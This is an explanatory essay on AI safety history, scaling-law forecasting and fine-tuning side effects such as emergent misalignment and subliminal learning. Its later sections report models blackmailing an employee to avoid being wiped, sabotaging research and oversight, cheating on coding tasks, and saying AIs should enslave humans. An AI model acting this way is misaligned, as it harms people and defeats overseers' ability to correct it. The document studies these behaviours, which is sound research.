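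Loosemore had an older reason for expecting a machine to care. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005), he argued that a mind that fully understood its own motives would no longer be governed only by the ones it started with. Brian Atkins, another member of SL4, had objected that a machine that only wants to make paperclips has no reason to change that goal, however well it understands itself. Loosemore replied that he sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, and afterwards wished he could switch off his anger for good. He attributed this wish to pure self-knowledge.

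But a father who regrets shouting at his son already cares about his son. A man without that affection could understand his anger just as well and see no reason to remove it. Loosemore then imagined a machine that has only curiosity and is free to choose its other motives. He thought it would be "slightly inclined" towards compassion, because some other choices risked wiping out all sentient beings, but he admitted that nothing guaranteed this outcome. He added that the same machine would then shut down every rival AI until it could redesign their motives. How it used that power would depend on the slight inclination towards compassion.

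Loosemore claimed that the world's seven billion people were already swarm-relaxation intelligences, whereas nobody had ever built a general intelligence of the logical kind. This is fair evidence that minds can work without a single master goal, but it does little to show that such minds are safe, because many intelligent people throughout history have understood what others wanted and harmed them anyway.

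Language models have settled part of the argument in Loosemore's favour. They usually understand what a request means in context, and developers trained them without first writing down a formal definition of benevolence. They are also much closer to his swarm than to a logical planner. But this doesn't show that a more capable model will always act on what it understands.

### Many small minds in a virtual world

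In 2005 Loosemore had no swarm system to show, but he had a plan for finding out which designs worked. He wanted programming tools that would let researchers quickly build many different minds, change their underlying mechanisms and measure the effects. Researchers could put small minds with different motivational systems into simple virtual worlds and see whether the minds cooperated, how they responded to threats, and whether their motives stayed stable. Researchers might also follow the minds' "thoughts" and look for early signs of breakdown.

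Wilson doubted that the tools would help much, since anything general enough to build every kind of mind would be little more than a new programming language. He found the experiments reasonable in themselves, but called the plan "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic" because both the work and generalising from it were dangerous. He wrote that trying to find a stable, friendly motivational system by trial and error would probably get everyone killed. He also thought research on human reasoning errors showed that human-like minds were a bad starting point.

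Wilson was too pessimistic about the danger of small experiments. Researchers have since trained enormous numbers of simple agents in virtual worlds, and the agents often did things nobody wanted, but none came close to threatening humanity. His worry about generalisation was sounder, because good behaviour by agents with few options is weak evidence of how an agent with many more options will behave.

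### Goertzel's case for building first

Goertzel had known of Yudkowsky's worries since 2000, when Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind and suggested that it might stop trying to build general AI. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel writes that Yudkowsky also showed him Flare during the visit, a programming language Yudkowsky was developing to build general AI himself. In 2008 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known, helped fund Goertzel's OpenCog project and gave him the title of director of research.

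Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, attacked the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AI without something like a proof of safety will very probably end the human race. He accepted that advanced AI might do so. But he had found no clear argument that it was likely, so he put one together from what the institute's supporters usually told him. It had four parts:

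- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are fragile, so a machine whose values were only roughly human would soon drift away from them.
- An AI that reaches a certain level will quite probably improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it.
- If this happens to an AI without a provably friendly design, the result will very probably have no respect for people's right to exist.

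Goertzel found the first part plausible but wasn't convinced of it, and he had much less sympathy for the others. Human values have changed and taken many forms over time, which suggested to him that they are fairly robust. He thought runaway self-improvement was possible but very unlikely before a system was obviously as intelligent as a highly intelligent person, and he expected the path to that point to be gradual. In his 2025 reply, he added that developers start from some version of human values and build systems to serve at least some people, rather than picking a mind at random.

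In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel recalled that a member of the institute's staff had promised him a rigorous version of the argument but hadn't yet produced it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, said he also wished it had written up its major positions formally. Yudkowsky and Soares have since published a book-length argument. Much of it is about training rather than random minds, which answers part of Goertzel's complaint, but he considers it essentially the same argument as before.

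Goertzel also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. He argued that a proof about a physical machine depends on current physics, which scientists may revise, and that nobody knows how to state "friendly to humans" precisely. He strongly suspected that a general intelligence with realistic computing resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals however often it rewrote itself, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. His objection about physics is the weakest, because engineers rely on proofs about computer chips even though physics is incomplete. The difficulty of stating the goal is much more serious, and it affects any proof method.

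Goertzel proposed instead to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study their ethics as well as their thinking, and try to develop a solid theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together on a next step, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing development, or building an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. OpenCog was to be one of the early systems. In 2012 Goertzel said it was about half implemented, and he expected the finished program to be a childlike mind that people would have to educate.

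Goertzel also thought delay would do harm, because advanced AI could cure diseases and greatly extend life. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, and we count only people now alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. So Goertzel can't defend going ahead just by pointing out that catastrophe is unproven. He needs the risk to be small, or at least hard to reduce by waiting. He argued for the second when he wrote that humanity won't voluntarily halt technological progress.

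That claim creates a problem for his plan, which includes a pause among the options humanity might choose once it has a theory. If nobody can stop development, the theory can affect how people build a superhuman AI but not whether they do.

### How much assurance is enough

Yudkowsky's standard was extremely high but not absolute. When Steinhardt pressed him in 2013, he said he would happily accept a 99.99999% chance that a superintelligence would work as intended. Testing alone could not realistically establish that figure, since even 95% confidence in it would take about 30 million trials without a failure. Yudkowsky didn't believe that statistical testing could justify even 90%, because a superintelligence would operate under conditions its makers had never tested. He thought any method that could justify 90% could reach the higher figure with a little more effort. Muehlhauser compared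 the task to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers prove some properties, test some parts, and add spare hardware in case others fail.

Neither Loosemore nor Goertzel set a numerical threshold for going ahead. Loosemore based his case on a design in which no single error could control the system's behavior, supported by experiments that showed no sign of breakdown. Goertzel wanted a theory supported by experiments, and he left the final decision to humanity as a whole. In 2025 he still held that nothing can guarantee a good outcome, but he hoped to make one more likely through the system's design, broad control over it, and beneficial early uses that would shape its values.

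Current practice most resembles Goertzel's stepwise experiment. Companies build a model, study its behaviour, change its training and then build a stronger one. Even research on self-improving programs now relies on trials. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, discuss coding agents that edit their own code. Researchers have favoured the versions of these agents that score best on programming tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a high score doesn't reliably show which version will lead to further improvements, even when the only aim is better programming.

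Today's models also resemble Loosemore's design in that their behaviour comes from many small influences, even where a company has written out the principles it wants them to follow. But Goertzel doesn't think the companies are carrying out his plan. He thinks language models lack the structure needed for human-level AI, and that training a system towards narrow aims such as predicting text or making profits is a bad way to give it values. The companies also move on to stronger systems without the solid theory that was supposed to come first, and mostly decide for themselves when to do so.

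## Whether the abilities of larger models can be forecast

AI companies have no full theory of how their models work, but they can forecast some things about a new model before they train it. They measure a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict the value for a much larger one. Researchers found these curves by experiment rather than deriving them from the arithmetic of single units. Loosemore said people would have to learn about complex systems by experiment. The curves are also the best evidence for Goertzel's hope that building limited systems first would lead to a theory.

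### Curves through small models

The loss follows such a curve more closely than any other quantity. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that actually came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 1.8 to about 17%. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the resources spent on training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses

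L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the amount of computation and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from small models. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computation went into training, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose three small models, each trained with ten times the computation of the one before, end with losses of 3.000, 2.589 and 2.262. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.411 and the second by 0.327, which is 0.794 times as much. If this ratio holds, the next two increases will lower it by 0.260 and 0.206, so a model trained with 100 times the computation of the largest one will end at about 1.796. (With C measured in units of the smallest run, a is 2, b is −0.1 and c is 1.)

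OpenAI did this for GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. It fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using any partial results. The forecast was very close to GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, which wasn't in the training data.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training finished. The forecasts were accurate except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. But the method works least well for abilities that small models lack, because researchers cannot extrapolate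 from success rates too low to measure.

Even the loss follows a predictable curve only when models are well tuned, and researchers who tune carelessly may not see the curve at all. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recount that an influential 2020 study advised developers to increase the size of their models much faster than the amount of training text, and that early language models had too little training as a result. A second study, in 2022, concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. The problem arose partly because small models are very sensitive to the settings engineers choose before training, such as how much each step changes the weights. Lourie and colleagues fitted a curve to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on larger ones, up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With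 64 they could see one, but it forecast poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

### Abilities that seem to arrive suddenly

The loss doesn't directly measure what a model can do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that the loss is predictable but particular abilities often aren't, much as seasonal averages are easier to forecast than tomorrow's weather. Its clearest example was three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

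In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training method might be to blame. Google later got above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion weights, which showed that GPT-3 had been too small.

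In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model scores a point only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it scores the point with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
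|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If *p* rises steadily as models grow, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A researcher who looked only at the right-hand column would report a new ability, even though it was predictable from the left-hand column.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks they also measured the loss, and found it improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they pointed out that some jumps occur on tasks where the model only has to choose a category, so there are no per-step probabilities to multiply. Later work adds to this objection. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two large sets of multiple-choice questions during training. It reports that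 scores began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even on continuous measures such as the probability of the correct answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the sceptics defined a jump so strictly that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have shown one.

The sceptics are right that many jumps come from the scoring, but the chance of completing the whole task, shown in the right-hand column, often matters more in practice. Someone who needs a model to carry out ten steps of a cyberattack gets very little help from one that completes each step 60% of the time, and a great deal from one that completes each step 99% of the time. Forecasting this also requires a very accurate estimate of *p*, the success rate per step. If researchers predict 90% and the truth is 93%, they will expect the model to complete the task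 35% of the time when it will do so 48% of the time.

### Why test scores are harder to forecast than loss

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though each question has only one step. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigated why, using five families of models and twelve tests. On a typical test, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer rose closely in line with its training computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared this probability with those of the wrong answers listed, and it fell further when they recorded only whether the model was right.

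For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong choice 3%, with most of the rest going to wordings that aren't among the choices. If a larger model raises these to 4% and 5%, it has doubled the probability of the right answer but still gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, researchers therefore also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong choices.

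Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the experiment could also change the pattern. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho add that better methods might overcome these problems.

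In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of publicly available models to predict how accuracy on a task would change as training continued. Its forecasts on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. This shows that scores are more regular than simple formulas suggest. However, an average error of two points can include a few large misses, and a network trained on past models has no examples of an ability that no model has yet had.

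Researchers could avoid some of these problems by forecasting the loss first and then working out which abilities models have at that loss. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. But this finding can't show which abilities a model would have at a loss that no model has reached. It also applies only to training on text prediction, and developers now do a great deal of further training after that. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy follows simple laws under controlled conditions, but also studies showing that later training makes models with similar amounts of computation perform very differently.

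### The same recipe with a different seed

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small models to add numbers. The models trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers with 40.

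At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could mostly do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. A researcher who trained one model per size could get either a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on the random seeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method didn't cause the split.

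This complicates both sides of the dispute over emergence. Suppose a model's chance of acquiring some ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. The chance rises steadily, but someone who trains one model at each size will usually see failures followed by successes, and will place the apparent threshold wherever the first success happened to fall. Individual models do differ sharply, as Wei and colleagues thought, but there need not be a particular size at which the ability becomes available.

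*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in language models with 14 to 410 million weights, trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, and the others learned it at very different points in training. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, and on average they did so earlier.

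They also traced most of the ability to changes in the model's attention heads, small units that determine how much each earlier fragment of text influences the next one. The researchers took a copy of the model saved just before it acquired the ability and replaced the patterns in up to 16 heads with those from just afterwards. The copy then gained most of the ability. In this simple case, the jump was a real change inside the model, which people could explain afterwards although they couldn't have predicted when it would happen.

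Training the largest models many times is too expensive, so the evidence on larger models is indirect. Zhao and colleagues took a finished model with half a billion weights, reset two of its last parts to random values, and retrained it from 80 different seeds. With one mix of training text, some of the 80 retrained models learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required form and others didn't. A model three times as large learned reliably from the same mix. This variation therefore shrinks as an ability becomes easy for models of a given size. It probably matters most for abilities at the limit of what a new model can learn. A company that trains its largest model only once could at best forecast the odds that the model will learn those abilities.

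### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers also need to know how often a finished model will do something harmful. A test of 1,000 questions with no harmful answers is weak evidence about this, because the public may ask billions. A model's answers vary when someone repeats a question, so every question has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if it is only one in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from the same test by measuring this probability for each question.

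Jones and colleagues then look at the questions most likely to draw a harmful answer. Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful answer to the worst one in n questions. Each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor. They fit this trend to the ten highest scores in the test. For example, if the worst question in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should then shrink to about 2.67 for the worst in 10,000, a probability of 0.2%, and to about 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, or 1.7%. So even if a test of 1,000 questions produced no harmful answers, one of the next 100,000 could produce one about once in 60 attempts.

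They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful answer. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all settings, they came that close 72% of the time, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, which understates the risk. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. In a smaller, more realistic test, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one question would succeed in more than half of attempts.

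These forecasts of events that hadn't happened in the test are useful, but they extend only to use at most about a thousand times larger than the test, and real use can be much larger than that. Like any test, the method also assumes that later questions resemble the ones tried, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their questions to the model.

### How well people have forecast AI

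Companies and governments rely on people's judgement as well as curves fitted to experiments. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

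Todd was more optimistic than most, but even he expected AI to solve only 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The largest error was in forecasts about problems that mathematicians hadn't solved. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

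Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. In the table of ten-step tasks, too, a model that scores close to zero may be only a few steady improvements away from success.

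Other forecasting records are less one-sided. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that forecasters' median predictions for the end of 2025 were mostly close. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their one large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their prediction was 20 percentage points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress was about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. Revenue grew slightly faster than they expected, but scores on a leading programming test rose more slowly.

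So people have erred in both directions, and they did fairly well over a single year on existing tests. Todd's list is also weaker evidence of general bias than its length suggests, because most of its questions depended on whether one fast trend would continue, and forecasters who got that wrong were bound to miss many of them. AI may soon help. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, though researchers don't yet know how well this carries over to other kinds of questions.

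### Average skill and rare harm

The loss is easy to forecast largely because it is an average over so much text, but this also makes it a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose a model's loss is normal except on one fragment of text in a million, where it rises from 2 to 12. The average rises by only 0.00001, far too little to notice on a scaling curve, even though the fragment might be the start of an instruction to disable a safety system.

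Forecasts are more useful when developers can name a dangerous ability in advance and divide it into steps. If they measure each step in smaller models, they can see improvement long before any model completes the whole task. These forecasts won't be precise, and forecasters' worst error for 2025 was about hacking. But the forecasts can still help developers decide when to start testing more often and restricting access.

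Researchers can't use scaling curves to forecast an ability that nobody has thought to measure. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found inputs that made it discuss any subject they liked. This gave them access to almost everything GPT-3 could do, though the designers had meant the game for one purpose. Scaling curves would not have helped the designers foresee this, because the ability was already in the model and they hadn't tested for it.

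The curves also describe how well a model performs a task, but Yudkowsky worried about what a capable system would choose to do. Jones and colleagues come closest to forecasting such choices. They gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and used multiple-choice questions to measure how often it chose actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of such a choice that any set of instructions would produce, and were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They caution that a model's choices on these questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

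So experimenters can forecast average skill well, specific abilities roughly, and the frequency of a specified bad behaviour to within about a factor of ten in most cases, provided that use resembles the test. If developers can tolerate one failure in a million, an error of that size doesn't matter when the forecast is one in a billion, but when the forecast is one in two million, the true rate could exceed that limit. A safety margin also doesn't protect them against behaviours they never thought to forecast.

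## Whether a change in training has only the effects intended

Developers usually change a finished model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Examples about one subject may also change the model's behaviour on others, because the same weights produce both. If learned systems are knarly, some of these side effects should be large and surprise the developers. Researchers have documented several such surprises since 2025 and explained some of them.

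### Insecure code and hostile answers

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes expressed admiration for dictators, recommended dangerous acts or wrote that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, while the original model gave none. The team called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published the work.

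Two control conditions help isolate the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, so training on code doesn't by itself cause the misbehavior. Models also stayed well behaved when the training examples showed an assistant supplying insecure code to users who had asked for it for a computer security class, so flawed code isn't enough either. It seems to matter whether the examples show an assistant harming people who trust it.

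Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it wasn't specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers made models broadly misaligned whatever the subject, and training on correct answers did not. When asked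 for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The fine-tuning made a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests about as misaligned as the ordinary one, which suggests that the misalignment was not simply a loss of safety training. The wrong answers might also have carried hidden traces of the model that wrote them, which had been told to answer incorrectly. To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. When they rewarded wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini also became misaligned in several subjects.

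More realistic training had milder effects. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on the 44 questions, though they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Fine-tuning on human-written text produced broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns called features, of which theirs had 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 features that had grown most. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they "steered" the model. If *h* is the list of numbers passing through a middle layer and *d* is the direction that corresponds to a feature,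 steering replaces *h* with

*h* + α*d*,

where a positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. Ten features stood out. Strengthening them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them made the misaligned models behave better.

The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to words spoken by morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona feature alone separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Misaligned versions of o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

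Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character while learning to predict text. Malicious characters give bad advice more often than helpful ones do, so making a malicious character more prominent is an easy way to lower the loss on examples of bad advice. This also makes the model more likely to show that character's other habits.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a general version of this idea, the persona selection model, in which training works like a search for the sort of assistant that would have produced the examples. An idealised calculation shows how this could make a model change abruptly. Suppose a helpful character gives bad advice in 2% of its answers and a malicious one in 20%. By Bayes' rule, each bad answer multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by 0.20/0.02 = 10, and each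 good answer multiplies them by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. The evidence therefore favours the malicious character once more than about 8% of the answers are bad. If 5 answers in 100 are bad, it favours the helpful character by about 2,400 to 1, and if 25 are bad, it favours the malicious character by more than 10¹⁸ to 1.

Real training is less tidy than this, but Wang and colleagues did find thresholds when they mixed good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were bad, but for code it took 75%. Under the persona explanation, the reason may be that well-meaning programmers often write insecure code by mistake, so such code is weaker evidence of a character's intentions. The persona explanation also fits the control with the computer security class, where a helpful assistant would have supplied the same code.

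The same reasoning should apply to characters who aren't malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a follow-up from late 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved in other conversations as if it were in the nineteenth century, and described the telegraph as a recent invention. Nothing in the examples was false or harmful, but a writer from that period would have been likely to produce them.

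A feature that grows during fine-tuning could still be a symptom of the change rather than something already in the model that fine-tuning made use of. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists, and comparing their effects with those of random sets of the same size. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for where the features come from. They found similar features in four open-weight models, and steering a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

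*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart, rather than only shifting it from one character to another. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while also training it to preserve its other characters' original answers to questionnaires. If the assistant still turned hostile while the other characters stayed intact, the damage wouldn't be needed to explain the hostility.

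Developers can already use the persona explanation in a limited way. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model's answers to the 44 questions showed no misalignment at that level. Monitoring the feature would have warned developers before the model's behaviour changed. The misalignment was also easy to undo. Training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1%, and training on the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

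### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Emergent misalignment starts from bad examples, which a careful developer might find and remove, but Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from examples that never mention it. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with some animal, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's animal. They called this subliminal learning. It worked reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but mostly failed when teacher and student came from different original models.

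The dependence on a shared origin has a mathematical explanation, and Cloud and colleagues proved a version of it. Suppose both models start with the weights *w*, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change *d*, so that its weights are *w* + *d*. Let *J* be the table that records how strongly each output responds to each weight. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

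*d* · (η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, whatever inputs the researchers use, so imitating the teacher on number sequences never moves the student away from it overall and usually moves it closer. If the student started from different weights, the same outputs would require different changes, and the argument would fail.

The algebra gives the direction of the change, but not its size or whether a particular trait will become noticeable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper's evidence comes from models with public weights, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it can't settle what happened in the GPT experiments.

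Engels and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind, ran into a similar problem in practice. Companies often train a new model on answers written by an older "teacher" model, and filter out answers that show unwanted traits. Engels and Nanda found that this filtering often works surprisingly poorly. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that was sometimes confused about the date and would resort to blackmail in a contrived test. For both traits, leaving certain small sets of prompts out of the training didn't remove the trait, but having a different teacher answer them did. Perhaps the remaining examples from the first teacher still carried the trait, and the other teacher's answers counteracted it. Engels and Nanda hadn't found which examples, or which qualities of them, were responsible.

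### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Unexpected generalisation can also help developers. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, sometimes behaved very badly in tests set in fictional scenarios. In one, the model works as an office assistant and learns from emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of fixing this. They measured success by the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

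Researchers generated about 10,000 training examples of good behaviour in similar situations, in which an assistant with a strong goal has an unethical way to achieve it and doesn't take it. Training on these reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers in which the assistant also discussed its values and why it was declining, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much text of this kind, it fell to about 1%.

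A much smaller set of examples that resembled the tests far less produced the same improvement. In these examples, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The set contained 3 million tokens (fragments of text), compared with about 85 million for the larger set of test-like examples. The smaller set's quality depended heavily on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit a document setting out the principles Anthropic wants it to follow. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

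Training on test-like examples lowered the scores on the three tests but not the rate of misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so it made the problem harder to detect. The model trained on advice did best in the audits. Anthropic had used test-like examples in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

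Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when it was given tools and put in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. If so, better stories should help. In one comparison, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Further reinforcement learning didn't erase the benefit. But the researchers don't know which qualities of the stories matter. They also tried a great many datasets before finding the best ones, so their most striking results aren't typical of what alignment training does.

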